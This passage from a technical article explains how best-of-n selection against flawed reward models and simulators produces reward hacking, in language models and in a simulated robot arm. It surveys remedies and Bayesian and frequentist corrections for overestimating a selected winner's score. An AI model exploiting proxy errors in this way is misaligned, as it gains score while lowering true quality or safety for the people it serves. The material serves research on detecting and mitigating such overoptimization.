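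*Best-of-Poisson* runs best-of-n with a random number of samples, equal to one plus a draw from a Poisson distribution with mean μ. With μ = 3, it uses four samples on average, and only one about 5% of the time. The method approximates the distribution with the highest average proxy score for a given KL divergence, which no one can compute for a language model. Khalaf and colleagues calculate that best-of-Poisson needs at most 0.007 more divergence than this ideal to reach the same proxy score. But it is near-optimal only for the proxy score, so it doesn't protect against a reward model's mistakes.

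HedgeTune, their algorithm for choosing the setting, requires a set of responses with both a proxy score and a true score. For best-of-n it works like this:

1. Replace each response's proxy score with its percentile u.
2. For a given n, weight each response's true score by n × u^(n−1), the density of the winner. With n = 10, a response at the 99th percentile gets a weight of about 9, and one at the median gets about 0.02.
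3. The weighted average estimates the true reward of best-of-n.
4. Find the n at which this average stops rising.

The true scores are the hardest part of the calibration data to collect. Khalaf and colleagues suggest collecting them once, using either a stronger reward model that is too slow for everyday use or a language model as judge. This replaces the weaker scorer's mistakes with the stronger one's. A large n also requires a large calibration set. The winner of 1,000 samples comes from the top 0.5% of responses by reward model score more than 99% of the time, and a calibration set of 1,000 responses has only about five from that group.

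In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues deliberately made a reward model wrong on the top-scoring 5% of 60,000 responses to a single prompt. Well-tuned soft selection then earned about 10% more true reward than best-of-n once n reached about 50. The size of this gain depends on the flaw they built in. They also trained proxy reward models with 44 million weights on the preferences of a larger gold model, in some cases with a quarter of the preference labels wrong. They tested these proxies on 800 prompts with 12,600 responses each. Tuning found the peak in cases where true reward rose and then declined, but when a proxy always disagreed with the gold model, the best setting was no selection.

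### When wrong answers have the longer tail

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) describes when selection fails on problems with checkable answers. Best-of-n succeeds only if the highest-scoring correct response outscores the highest-scoring incorrect one. With few samples, the average scores of correct and incorrect responses matter most, so selection raises the chance of getting a response from the group with the higher average. With many samples, the winner comes from the upper tail of one group's scores, so the group with the wider spread has the advantage.

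If both groups' scores are normal, reward hacking occurs when correct responses have the higher mean and incorrect ones have the larger standard deviation. For example, suppose 30% of a model's responses are correct. Correct responses score 1 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and incorrect ones score 0 with a standard deviation of 1.4. The chance that a response is correct depends on its score:

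| Score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the response is correct | 27% | 44% | 50% | 45% | 28% | 11% |

With two samples, best-of-n picks a correct response 39% of the time, compared with 30% for a single sample. With 1,000 samples, the winner usually scores above 4, and responses that score this high are less likely to be correct than one picked at random.

Yano and colleagues estimate the turning point by finding the n at which the two groups' highest scores should be about equal:

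n* = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) )

In the example, n* is about 23, but it is extremely sensitive to the spread of the incorrect responses. With a standard deviation of 1.3 instead of 1.4, n* would be about 260, and with 1.2 it would be about 268,000. A small error in estimating the spread can therefore change the conclusion from stopping now to sampling almost indefinitely.

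When selection against a reward model works, it also reduces failures more slowly than perfect selection would. If someone could always recognise a correct answer, the failure rate in the example would fall exponentially with n, to 2.8% with ten samples and 0.08% with twenty. With normally distributed reward scores, the failure rate falls only as a power of n, even when the correct responses have the longer tail.

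Yano and colleagues tested the theory on 2,878 problem-model pairs, with problems from mathematics and programming benchmarks. They used 10,000 responses for each pair and scored them with six openly available reward models. Correct responses scored higher on average, but the scores of incorrect responses often varied more, which is the pattern that leads to hacking.

Their remedy does not require knowing the correct answers. As responses arrive, the program fits two normal distributions to their scores and assumes that the one with the higher mean contains the correct responses. It stops sampling if the lower distribution has the wider spread and the estimated n* has already passed, but never before 32 samples. With a reward model that was especially prone to hacking, the rule beat ordinary best-of-n on the datasets where hacking occurred and used fewer samples. It did not improve accuracy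 where accuracy kept rising with n. The rule could mislead a developer on hard problems, where the model may produce no correct responses and the higher distribution may just contain more persuasive mistakes. Yano and colleagues discuss such misassignment but consider it rare and add a safeguard.

### Penalising scores that look unreliable

A developer can also keep n large and lower the scores of suspicious responses. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, do this by training several reward models, called an *ensemble*, and comparing their scores. Their five models had the same data and settings and differed only in their random seeds. They tried three ways to combine the scores:

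- The mean of the five.
- The lowest of the five.
- The mean minus a penalty proportional to the variance.

Suppose the five models give response A scores of 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.0, and response B scores of 5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 1.5. B has the higher mean, 2.2 against 2.0, because one model gave it a 5. A wins under the other two rules. Its lowest score is 1.9 against B's 1, and subtracting half the variance from the mean gives A 2.0 and B 1.2.

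Coste and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' design with openly available models and n up to 12,500. They also ran a version with 25% of the comparisons mislabelled, to imitate disagreement among human judges. With accurate labels, all three rules improved the final gold score by up to about 30% over the average single reward model, and none led to a decline. With the mislabelled data, the gains reached about 75%, but the gold score declined under the mean, though not under the two cautious rules.

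These are large gains, but the method relies on disagreement between the reward models. All five learned from the same comparisons and started from the same pretrained model, so a mistake they all learned from the data would not show up as disagreement. The second reward model in a sample-splitting scheme has the same weakness. The gold model in these experiments was itself a reward model, so they don't show whether people would judge the gains to be as large.

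Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, use a single reward model and penalise unusual responses, a method they call *caution*. They train a small second network on ordinary responses from the language model to predict the reward model's internal representation of each response. Its predictions are much less accurate for unusual responses, so its squared error serves as the penalty. Training this network requires prompts and sampled responses but no correct answers.

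They tested caution with a 3-billion-parameter language model, the OASST reward model and up to 512 samples per question. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K's training questions. The table shows accuracy in percent, first at the best number of samples and then at 512.

| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 79.3 → 71.5 | 82.6 → 81.1 | 81.3 → 80.3 |
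| MATH-500, harder mathematics | 11.5 → 8.5 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 13.6 → 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard, varied reasoning | 17.3 → 1.7 | 18.5 → 11.0 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

On GSM8K, caution scores 9.6 points higher than the reward model alone at 512 samples. Yu and colleagues report a larger improvement, 15.5%, but they compare caution's best result with the reward model's result at 512 samples. They also write that accuracy on GSM8K kept rising with n, but it ends 1.5 points below its peak. The optimizer's curse may explain some of that drop, because the peak is the highest of several noisy accuracies measured on the same questions.

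On the two harder tests, choosing by the penalty alone did best, so adding the reward model's score made the choice worse. Picking the most familiar response resembles picking the answer that most checkpoints agree on, and it works as long as the model's typical responses are good. Some of the gain may come from formatting. In one example, the response that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was long, wrong and missing the required final line, and the penalty moved it down to 996th place. Networks that predicted the reward model's representation more accurately gave lower final accuracy, probably because they also predicted the representations of unusual responses well.

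### Choosing a robot's next movement

Best-of-n sampling can also be used to choose actions. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, studied a simulated robot arm controlled by a model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. At each decision, the model proposes N short sequences of movements. A physics simulator predicts the result of each and scores it for safety and progress on the task. The robot carries out the highest-scoring sequence for five control steps, then chooses again. An episode can therefore involve up to 40 selections, each subject to the optimizer's curse.

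The researchers built known errors into the simulator's predictions and compared the results with those from an accurate simulator. They ran 60 tasks ten times each, with N up to 75. The *safe completion* rate is the share of episodes in which the robot finished the task without breaking a safety rule. Soft selection in the table works like soft best-of-n, and its results are for the best sharpness setting that Khattar and colleagues tried.

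| | Safe completion, highest score | Safe completion, soft selection | Violations, highest score | Violations, soft selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 53.0% | 7.8% | 5.2% |
| Simulated arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 52.2% | 9.5% | 7.2% |
| Predicted positions off by about 10 cm | 44.5% | 45.8% | 9.8% | 8.2% |

Without selection, the robot completed 43.8% of episodes safely and broke a rule in 10.3%. With an accurate simulator and N = 75, it completed 49.8% safely and broke a rule in 4.5%. Averaged over the three kinds of error, selecting the highest score among 75 gave 47.0% and 9.1%, slightly better than no selection.

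Khattar and colleagues highlight steep declines in groups of tasks that they chose after seeing the results. In one group, which involves working near people, safe completion fell from 82% at N = 30 to 70% at N = 75. Choosing the worst-looking groups exaggerates the decline, just as choosing the best-looking checkpoint exaggerates its score. When the researchers repeated this group with 18 runs per task, safe completion still fell, from 77% to 64%, but another highlighted group showed a weaker pattern.

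Their count of individual decisions is better evidence of the mechanism. They reused the same saved decisions under the position errors, considered only the first N proposals for each, and chose the most promising one that the simulator predicted to be safe. The number of chosen actions that were actually unsafe rose from 95 with N = 5 to 161 with N = 75. No rule based on the simulator's predictions can filter out these actions, because the simulator predicts that they are safe.

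Soft selection added 1 to 4 percentage points of safe completion. With 600 episodes per setting, a difference of 4 points is only about one and a half standard errors, and the best of several settings will look better than it is. No setting was best for both safety and completion under every kind of error. In two cases, soft selection with a flawed simulator beat the accurate simulator's 49.8%. This could be chance, or the accurate simulator's score, which covers only the next five steps, could be an imperfect proxy for finishing the task.

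Khattar and colleagues also refit the score's weights on safety and progress, using accurate scores of saved decisions. Across the tasks not used for fitting, this helped slightly when the simulated arm responded too strongly but lowered safe completion from 54.2% to 48.8% when it responded too weakly. For the position errors, the fitted weight on safety was zero, and safe completion rose by about 2 points while violations rose by 0.7 points.

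### What each remedy requires

None of these studies compares all the remedies on the same tasks, so we can't rank the remedies by how much they help. The remedies differ more clearly in what a developer needs to use them.

| Remedy | What the developer needs | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| HedgeTune | True scores for a sample of responses, with enough of them near the top of the proxy's range | The prompts change, or the source of the true scores is also flawed |
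| Soft selection | A sharpness setting, which takes true outcomes to choose well | No single setting suits every kind of error |
| Early stopping | The reward scores of at least 32 responses, on problems with right and wrong answers | Incorrect responses form the higher-scoring group |
| Ensemble with a cautious rule | Several reward models, and the computing to score every response with each | All the models share the same mistake |
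| Caution | Unlabelled prompts, sampled responses, access to the reward model's internals and a penalty weight | Good responses are unusual, or typical ones are poor |

A developer with no true scores can use early stopping, an ensemble or caution, but can't check whether they worked. Even a small set of human judgements is therefore valuable, for instance on whether people prefer the response that the reward model scores highest out of 16 to a single sampled response.

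Keeping n small is the precaution that takes the least computing. If the reward model's errors are independent and normal, the best of 16 responses captures about 55% of the real gain from 1,000, with 1.6% of the computing. Real quality is also less likely to decline at 16 than at 1,000, although a decline can start within the first few samples if the reward model is bad enough. Very large n takes a lot of computing. Coste and colleagues needed about 700 hours on high-end graphics processors to generate and score 12,500 responses for each of 1,000 prompts.

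## Correcting the winner's score

A developer with no unused test items left can still correct the winner's score by calculation. Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian method for this, which they call "disciplined skepticism". It has four steps:

1. The developer states a *prior*, a probability distribution for the candidates' true values before seeing any scores.
2. The developer states how accurate each score is.
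3. Bayes' rule combines the two into a *posterior* distribution for each candidate's true value. The average of this distribution is the *posterior mean*.
4. The developer chooses the candidate with the highest posterior mean and reports that number instead of the score.

If true values and errors are both normally distributed, the posterior mean is the weighted average from Rasmusen's model. In the example of 20 checkpoints, that average lowered the winner's score from 65.9% to about 62.4%.

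The posterior standard deviation is √(4 × 6 / 10), or about 1.5 points, so the winner's true success rate lies between 59.3% and 65.4% with 95% probability. The usual 95% interval around the raw score runs from 61.1% to 70.7%, but intervals calculated this way contain the winner's true success rate only about three quarters of the time.

### Why the disappointment disappears

Let V be the list of all scores, M_i the posterior mean of candidate i, and w the candidate with the highest posterior mean.

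1. Once the developer knows V, every M_i is a fixed number, and so the identity of w is fixed too.
2. Given V, the expected true value of w is M_w, because that is the definition of a posterior mean.
3. The expected difference between M_w and μ_w is therefore zero for every possible list of scores, and so it is zero on average.

This doesn't contradict the earlier proof that the winner disappoints, because that proof assumes an unbiased estimate for the truly best candidate, and shrunk scores are biased downward for good candidates. The best of the 20 checkpoints truly solves about 63.7%, but its shrunk score averages only about 61.5%. Shrinkage underrates the best candidates by just enough to cancel the upward bias from picking the highest score.

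*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), a blog post on Smith and Winkler's paper, gives a short argument that the method also leads to choices that are at least as good on average. Let t be the candidate with the highest raw score. Given V, the expected true value of w exceeds that of t by M_w − M_t, which can't be negative because w has the highest posterior mean. So choosing by posterior mean beats choosing by raw score on average, unless the two rules always pick equally good candidates.

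Both proofs assume that the developer's prior matches the real distribution of true values.

### When the correction changes the choice

When candidates take tests of different lengths, correcting their scores can reverse the ranking, even if one raw score is well ahead. Suppose the candidates' true success rates average 60% with a standard deviation of 4 points, and candidate A has a short test while candidate B has a long one.

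| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | 50 | 1,000 |
| Score | 70% | 66% |
| Standard error, in points | 6.9 | 1.5 |
| Reliability | 0.25 | 0.87 |
| Posterior mean | 62.5% | 65.2% |

B is the better choice, although A scored four points higher. A would need to score about 81% on its 50 items to overtake B. Given these results, the probability that B is truly better is about 77%.

The developer can also check how much the choice depends on the assumed spread. A and B have equal posterior means when the spread is 8.1 points, and B has the higher mean for any smaller spread. A developer who is unsure whether the spread is 3 or 6 points would therefore choose B either way.

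Another approach, recommended by a commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, is to take extra measurements of the options that look best and try to show that they aren't. Testing A on another 950 items would reverse the choice about 19% of the time. On average, it would raise the true value of the final choice by only about a third of a point, so it is probably not worth much effort here.

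The correction can also change the ranking of candidates from different groups. Suppose checkpoints from one training recipe average 62% and those from another average 58%, both with a reliability of 0.4. A checkpoint from the first recipe that scores 65% has a posterior mean of 63.2%, while one from the second that scores 66% has a posterior mean of 61.2%.

### Where the prior comes from

The forum comments on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* are mostly about the prior. One reader liked the diagnosis but found it unclear which prior to use. Another objected that he either had no prior or would have to produce one in the same way as the estimates, so combining the two would achieve little.

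When there are many similar candidates, a developer can estimate the prior from their scores, an approach called *empirical Bayes*. Suppose the developer measures 20 checkpoints, and their scores average 60% with a variance of 10. The developer knows from the test length that noise contributes a variance of 6, so true differences must account for the other 4. The prior then has a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of 2 points, and the scores have a reliability of 0.4.

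A *hierarchical model* goes further by treating the group's mean and spread as unknown, with priors for each. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* describes a version, suggested by Smith and Winkler, that shrinks scores towards a weighted average of the developer's initial guess and the mean of the observed scores. Suppose the developer guessed a group mean of 55%, give or take 5 points, before testing. If 20 checkpoints average 60%, the combined estimate of the group mean is 59.9%, so the guess hardly matters. If only two checkpoints average 60%, the estimate is 59.2%.

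*James-Stein estimation* reaches a similar correction without assuming any prior. If N candidates have independent normal errors with the same variance e², and S is the sum of the squared distances of their scores from the average score, then

corrected score = average + (1 − (N − 3) × e² / S) × (score − average)

For the 20 checkpoints, S is 19 × 10, or 190, and the multiplier is 1 − 17 × 6 / 190, or 0.46. The correction lowers the winner's score from 65.9% to 62.7%. With four or more candidates, the corrected scores have a smaller total squared error on average than the raw scores, whatever the true values are.

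That guarantee covers the total squared error, not the error in the winner's score. Suppose 19 checkpoints have a true solve rate of 60% and one exceptional checkpoint has a true solve rate of 70%. The James-Stein correction nearly halves the total squared error across the 20, but it does worst on the exceptional checkpoint, the one the developer cares about most. That checkpoint's corrected score averages only about 65%, while its raw score would average 70%.

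### Tweedie's formula

A third method, *Tweedie's formula*, adjusts each score according to how quickly scores thin out around it. For normal errors with variance e²,

E[μ | V] = V + e² × (slope of the logarithm of the density of scores at V)

The density describes how common each score is among the candidates. Above the average it normally falls, so its slope is negative and the correction lowers the score. When it falls steeply, candidates with slightly lower true values are much more common, so a high score is more likely to come from one of them with good luck. For the 20 checkpoints, the slope of the log density at 65.9% is −5.9/10, or −0.59. The correction is 6 × (−0.59), or −3.5 points, which gives 62.4% again.

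The formula uses only the distribution of scores, which the developer can see, not the distribution of true values. According to Efron's *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011), Robbins first reported it in 1956. Efron proposes it as a simple correction for the largest of many estimates and examines its merits and limits.

The formula suits genetics, where researchers search very large numbers of genetic variants for links with a disease and then report the strongest ones. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* describes how Ferguson and colleagues apply it. They divide the range of scores into equal intervals, estimate the log density from the number of scores in each, and use its slope to correct every variant's score. The review contrasts this with a conditional likelihood method that corrects each variant's score without using the others.

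Twenty checkpoints are far too few for this, because the winner sits at the edge of the distribution, where there are few or no neighbours from which to estimate a slope. An error of 0.3 in the slope would change the winner's corrected score by 1.8 points. For a small group of checkpoints, a developer is better off assuming a normal distribution, which requires estimating only a mean and a spread.

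### What happens when the prior is wrong

The correction guarantees zero expected disappointment only if the prior is right. The next table shows how the winning checkpoint's corrected score depends on the developer's assumptions. The checkpoint's expected true success rate is 62.4%, given that true success rates actually average 60% with a standard deviation of 2 points.

| Assumed mean and standard deviation | Corrected score | Error in points |
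|---|---|---|
| 60% and 2 points (correct) | 62.4% | 0 |
| 60% and 4 points | 64.3% | +1.9 |
| 60% and 1 point | 60.8% | −1.5 |
| 65% and 2 points | 65.4% | +3.0 |
| 55% and 2 points | 59.4% | −3.0 |
| No correction | 65.9% | +3.5 |

Every wrong assumption in the table gives a more accurate score than no correction, though sometimes only slightly. An error in the assumed mean has the largest effect, because 60% of it carries over into the corrected score. If the assumed mean is more than about 6 points too high or too low, the corrected score is less accurate than the raw one. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* predicts that people will tend to choose priors that are too wide, because their priors reflect ignorance. This would leave part of the optimizer's curse uncorrected.

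Estimating the prior from the candidates avoids a badly wrong mean, but its spread is hard to estimate from a small group. About a third of the time, the scores of five checkpoints from the same population vary less than expected from noise alone. The estimated true spread is then zero, and every checkpoint gets the same corrected score. With 20 checkpoints this happens about 9% of the time, and with 100 almost never.

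In a commenter's puzzle beneath *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, ten boxes contain gold coins, and each is marked with an estimate of how many it holds. The first estimate, 50, is exact. The other nine are 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54, and each includes a random error equal to the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die. The naive choice is the box with the highest estimate, 60. But the commenter had put 45 coins in each of the nine uncertain boxes, so the first box was the best.

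Other readers protested that nobody had told them the nine boxes were alike. They could have roughly inferred this from the labels. The nine estimates have a variance of about 72, and the dice alone produce about 67, so the true contents seem to vary very little. Simple empirical Bayes shrinks the 60 to 49.4, which favors the first box. James-Stein shrinks it less, to 52, which favors the box marked 60. Both methods are respectable, but they lead to different choices because nine boxes don't provide enough information to settle the decision.

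### Outliers and mixed groups

The shape of the prior matters most for extreme scores. Under a normal prior, a checkpoint far above the rest is almost impossible, so most of its lead is attributed to luck. A heavy-tailed prior allows for an occasional exceptional checkpoint. Consider two priors with the same mean of 60% and the same standard deviation of 2 points, one normal and the other a Student's t with three degrees of freedom. The corrected scores are close for a score of 65.9%, which becomes 62.4% under the normal prior and 62.0% under the Student's t. But a score of 75% becomes 66% under the normal prior and 73% under the Student's t.

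*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) builds this flexibility into a model for correcting results across many experiments. Each experiment's true effect has a normal prior whose variance combines a global scale with a local factor for that experiment. The local factors follow an inverse gamma distribution, which in effect gives the true effects heavy tails, so the model can shrink outstanding results less. Analysts can fit the model by simulation, or more quickly by fixing each local factor at its most probable value.

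But more flexible models introduce more assumptions. Hayashi (2025) points out that the choice of prior, and of the *hyper-prior* for the prior's own parameters, significantly affects the results. Hayashi instead proposes a hierarchical model based on Efron's correction, which needs no hyper-prior. A developer without a strong reason to prefer one prior can try several and see whether the chosen candidate changes.

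Shrinkage also assumes that the candidates are *exchangeable*, meaning that the developer has only their scores to tell them apart. Zhao, Lee and Barnes (2010), in *On Application of the Empirical Bayes Shrinkage in Epidemiological Settings*, warn that the method can give erratic and even misleading results when group averages differ significantly. This warning seems too strong as a general rule, because large true differences raise the reliability and so reduce the shrinkage. The danger is greater when one prior covers two distinct populations.

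Suppose ten checkpoints come from a recipe that averages 55% and ten from a recipe that averages 65%, with the same noise and spread within each recipe as before. Pooled, the 20 checkpoints have a mean of 60% and appear to have a reliability of 0.83, so a checkpoint from the weaker recipe that scores 62% is corrected to 61.7%. Using its own recipe's mean and reliability would correct it to 57.8%. Shrinking each checkpoint's score towards its own recipe's average avoids this error.

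### Shared and systematic errors

A developer who estimates the prior from the scores also needs to know how much of the noise differs between candidates. In the earlier example, where all 20 checkpoints take the same 400 items, half of the error variance of 6 is shared. The shared half moves all the scores together, so the variance of the scores around their average is 7, the sum of the true variance of 4 and the unshared error variance of 3. Subtracting the full 6 gives an estimated true variance of 1 and a reliability of 0.14. The winner's 64.9% then shrinks to 60.7%, about two points below its expected true value of 62.8%. Estimating the noise from item-by-item differences between checkpoints avoids this error.

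Neither shrinkage nor a retest with the same grader removes systematic errors. If the grader gives every checkpoint five points too many, the winner scores 70.9% and shrinkage lowers that to 67.4%, which is still five points too high.

A grader that favours some checkpoints over others also makes the scores look more reliable than they are. Suppose this bias has a standard deviation of 2 points, the same as the true differences between checkpoints. The scores then have a variance of 4 + 4 + 6 = 14. The developer subtracts the noise variance of 6 and attributes the remaining 8 to true differences, although only 4 comes from them. The winner scores about 67.0%, which shrinks to 64.0% after correction, but it actually solves about 62.0%.

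### Dawid's selection paradox

Statisticians disagree about whether a Bayesian estimate needs a further correction for selection. García Rasines begins the discussion of this question in the lecture notes *Selective Inference* with Dawid's 1994 paper, *Selection paradoxes of Bayesian inference*.

The paradox can arise when a developer who knows nothing about ten checkpoints in advance gives each one a separate *flat prior*, which treats all true values as equally plausible. The posterior mean of the winner is then its raw score. Knowing that it came first doesn't lower this estimate, because the developer has already taken into account all ten scores, which determine the winner. Yet if the ten checkpoints are equally good, the winner's score is too high by 1.54 standard errors on average.

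Dawid traced the conflict to the mathematically convenient priors that Bayesians often use for problems with many unknowns, which he thought made unreasonable assumptions. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* offers a similar resolution for flat priors. A flat prior implies that true values are spread over an enormous range, so the best candidate would nearly always be far ahead and luck would add little to its score. If the true success rates of ten candidates had a standard deviation of 20 points, the best score on 100 items would be only about 1.8 points too high, compared with 7.5 points for ten identical copies. Nobody expects ten checkpoints of one model to differ that widely, and a prior that reflects this expectation corrects the winner's score.

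The same dispute arose in the forum comments. One reader suspected that the method just produces new estimates, so choosing the highest one brings back the original problem. Another replied, in effect, that a correct Bayesian expected value needs no further updating, and the proof above supports that reply. A third pointed out that separate Bayesian estimates for each option still go wrong if they leave out information the options share, such as the fact that they all come from one training run.

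In *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters*, a 2012 paper on García Rasines's list, Yekutieli argued that some Bayesian estimates do need adjusting, including those that rest on a non-informative prior and those about a fixed unknown quantity. The second case matters, for example, when a client hears only about successful tests. Suppose the usual population has a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of 2 points, the tests have 400 items, and a developer reports only scores of at least 65%. The client hears "66%".

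- If the developer trained a new checkpoint after every failure, the client should expect a true success rate of 62.4%, the ordinary posterior mean. The failures concern other checkpoints and don't affect this one.
- If the developer kept testing the same checkpoint on new items until it passed, the client should expect about 60%. Any checkpoint passes eventually, so the report is almost worthless.

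The second client has to include the selection in the calculation because the developer hid this checkpoint's failed tests. If the client had all the scores, Bayes' rule would need no special adjustment. The disagreement is therefore more about whether the prior is believable and whether the analyst sees all the data than about Bayes' rule.

### Gelman's version of the problem

The statistician Andrew Gelman returned to the subject in a July 2026 blog post, *The optimizer's curse*. He stresses that the optimizer's mistake is overestimating the value of its decisions, not making bad ones. In 2007, he, Rogard and Lu published a paper on a related problem without knowing of Smith and Winkler's work. Smith and Winkler consider one choice among many options, while Gelman and his coauthors consider many choices between two options and estimate the average result of those choices.

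AI developers face Gelman's version when they send each type of task to whichever of two models scores higher on it. Suppose both models solve 60% of every type of task, and the developer tests both on 100 separate items for each of 50 types. Each score then has a standard error of 4.9 points, and the higher of the two overstates the true success rate by 0.56 standard errors on average, or about 2.8 points. Averaging over the 50 types doesn't remove this bias, because every choice favours the lucky model. The combined system appears to solve 62.8% of tasks, with a standard error of only about 0.6 points, and the developer could easily mistake this for a real gain.

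Gelman, Rogard and Lu tested two remedies in simulations, one of which was hierarchical Bayes. Gelman notes that this is also Smith and Winkler's method. In the example, the gaps between the two models vary across task types about as much as noise alone would produce. A hierarchical model therefore shrinks the gaps nearly to zero, and the apparent gain mostly disappears.

The other was the *parametric bootstrap*. In its simplest form, the analyst treats the measured scores as the true values, simulates new tests, picks the winner of each simulation and subtracts the average overstatement from the real winner's score. This tends to correct too little, because the measured scores are more spread out than the true values, which makes the simulated winner look more clearly superior than it is. For the 20 checkpoints, it would remove about 2.8 of the 3.5 points of overstatement.

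### Confidence intervals without a prior

Some statisticians prefer to avoid priors. They look for an interval that contains the winner's true value at least 95% of the time, whatever the candidates' true values are.

The simplest approach is to compute an interval for every candidate, wide enough that all the intervals contain their candidates' true scores at once with 95% probability. The winner's interval is then valid however the developer chose the winner. For 20 checkpoints, each interval extends about 3.0 standard errors on either side of the score instead of 1.96. The winner's interval is 65.9% plus or minus 7.4 points.

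*Conditional inference* instead computes the distribution of the winner's score given that it won. With independent errors, it treats the runner-up's score as a floor for the winner's. If the runner-up scored 61%, the winner's 65.9% is well above the floor, and the 95% interval runs from 60.1% to 70.7%. If the runner-up scored 64.5%, which is more typical of 20 checkpoints, the interval runs from 49.8% to 70.4%. It is wider because a score just above the floor could come from a good checkpoint or from a much worse one that got extremely lucky. Zrnic and Fithian cite a proof by Kivaranovic and Leeb that such intervals have infinite expected length.

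Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey limit this problem with a *hybrid* method in *Inference on Winners* (2024). They first make intervals for all the candidates at once, using a small part of the 5% error allowance. They then calculate the conditional interval, also assuming that the winner's true value lies inside its first interval. If the first step used a tenth of the allowance, the winner's interval could extend at most 9.0 points below its score, to 56.9%, however close the runner-up was. Zrnic and Fithian object that the method requires normal errors whose variances and correlations the analyst knows or can estimate. The hybrid interval is also slightly too wide when the winner is obvious, because the first step always uses part of the allowance.

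Zrnic and Fithian's own method, the *zoom correction*, concentrates the error allowance on the candidates that could plausibly be the best:

1. Take a hypothetical set of true values for all the candidates.
2. Allow each score to miss its hypothetical true value by a common radius, or by half of that candidate's distance from the best one if this is larger. Choose the smallest radius for which all the scores stay within their margins with 95% probability.
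3. Keep the hypothetical set if all the observed scores fall within their margins.
4. Repeat for every possible set, and report the range of values that the surviving sets give to the winner.

Step 2 gives clearly inferior candidates such wide margins that they use almost none of the 5% allowance. Zrnic and Fithian prove a shortcut that makes step 4 practical to compute. To test whether the winner's true value could be some number t, a program only needs to check the single most favourable set, in which every rival's true value is as close to t as its own score permits. The program can then repeat this check over a grid of values of t.

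The method has no settings to tune and works even if the errors are correlated in an unknown way. It helps most when long tests have separated the leaders from the rest. Suppose 20 candidates each answer 10,000 items, with three close together at the top and the other 17 at least ten points behind. The winner's margin of error is then about 1.2 points, compared with 1.5 for intervals that cover all 20 candidates and 1.0 for an uncorrected interval.

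For the 20 closely grouped checkpoints, the zoom correction gives no advantage. A rival stops affecting the lower limit only if it trails the winner by more than about four times the margin, which is almost 30 points here. The next table compares the intervals for this example.

| Method | 95% interval for the winner | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 61.1 to 70.7% | Fails about a quarter of the time |
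| Posterior distribution | 59.3 to 65.4% | A correct prior |
| All candidates at once, or zoom correction | 58.5 to 73.3% | Reliable limits on the size of errors |
| Conditional, runner-up at 64.5% | 49.8 to 70.4% | Normal errors with known variances |

The Bayesian interval is less than half as wide as the zoom interval because the prior adds information. If the prior is wrong, the interval's stated 95% probability is wrong too. Developers who have trained many similar models probably know enough to use the Bayesian interval, while those testing something unfamiliar have more reason to accept the wider zoom interval.

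### When to correct and when to trust the top score

A correction can make an estimate noisier and therefore less useful. Berman and colleagues compared several methods in simulated experiments with different goals, and no method was best for every goal. To estimate the winner's own value when the options are similar, they recommend *cross-fitting*. The analyst splits the data into parts, chooses a winner with some of them, estimates its value with the rest, then swaps the roles and averages the results.

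The next table gives their recommendations for removing average bias. The first column is the true difference between two treatments, measured in standard deviations of individual outcomes.

| True difference | To estimate the winner's value | To estimate the best treatment's value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cross-fitting | Cross-fitting |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | Cross-fitting | Bootstrap correction |
| 0.8 | Uncorrected average | Uncorrected average |

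These differences are very large by the standards of checkpoint selection. For a model that solves 60% of items, 0.2 standard deviations is almost 10 percentage points and 0.8 is about 39. Checkpoints that differ by one percentage point fall near the top row, where cross-fitting works best.

The last two columns differ because the winner may not be the best option. In the running example, the winning checkpoint scores 3.5 points above its own true value but only about 2.2 points above the true value of the best checkpoint. The difference, about 1.3 points, is the expected regret. No single correction to the score can estimate both values. A developer shipping the winner should subtract 3.5.

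A correction does the most harm when a company needs convincing evidence that a new option beats the current one. Suppose the current model is known to solve 63% of tasks and a new one truly solves 66%. With 1,600 test items, an uncorrected test finds a statistically significant improvement about 69% of the time. If the developer uses half of the items only for choosing, a test on the other half finds one about 41% of the time. Berman and colleagues warn that companies may reject good changes for this reason. In their simulations, the hybrid intervals of Andrews and colleagues were also too wide. They propose a method based on *empirical likelihood*, which first tests whether the options are close to a tie and then adjusts the interval based on the result. Its intervals had the promised coverage in every setting they simulated.

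A developer who only has to ship one of several similar candidates with equally reliable scores can skip the correction and pick the one with the highest raw score, which uses all the data. Choosing by corrected gains didn't help Hu and Tang's self-improvement loops either.
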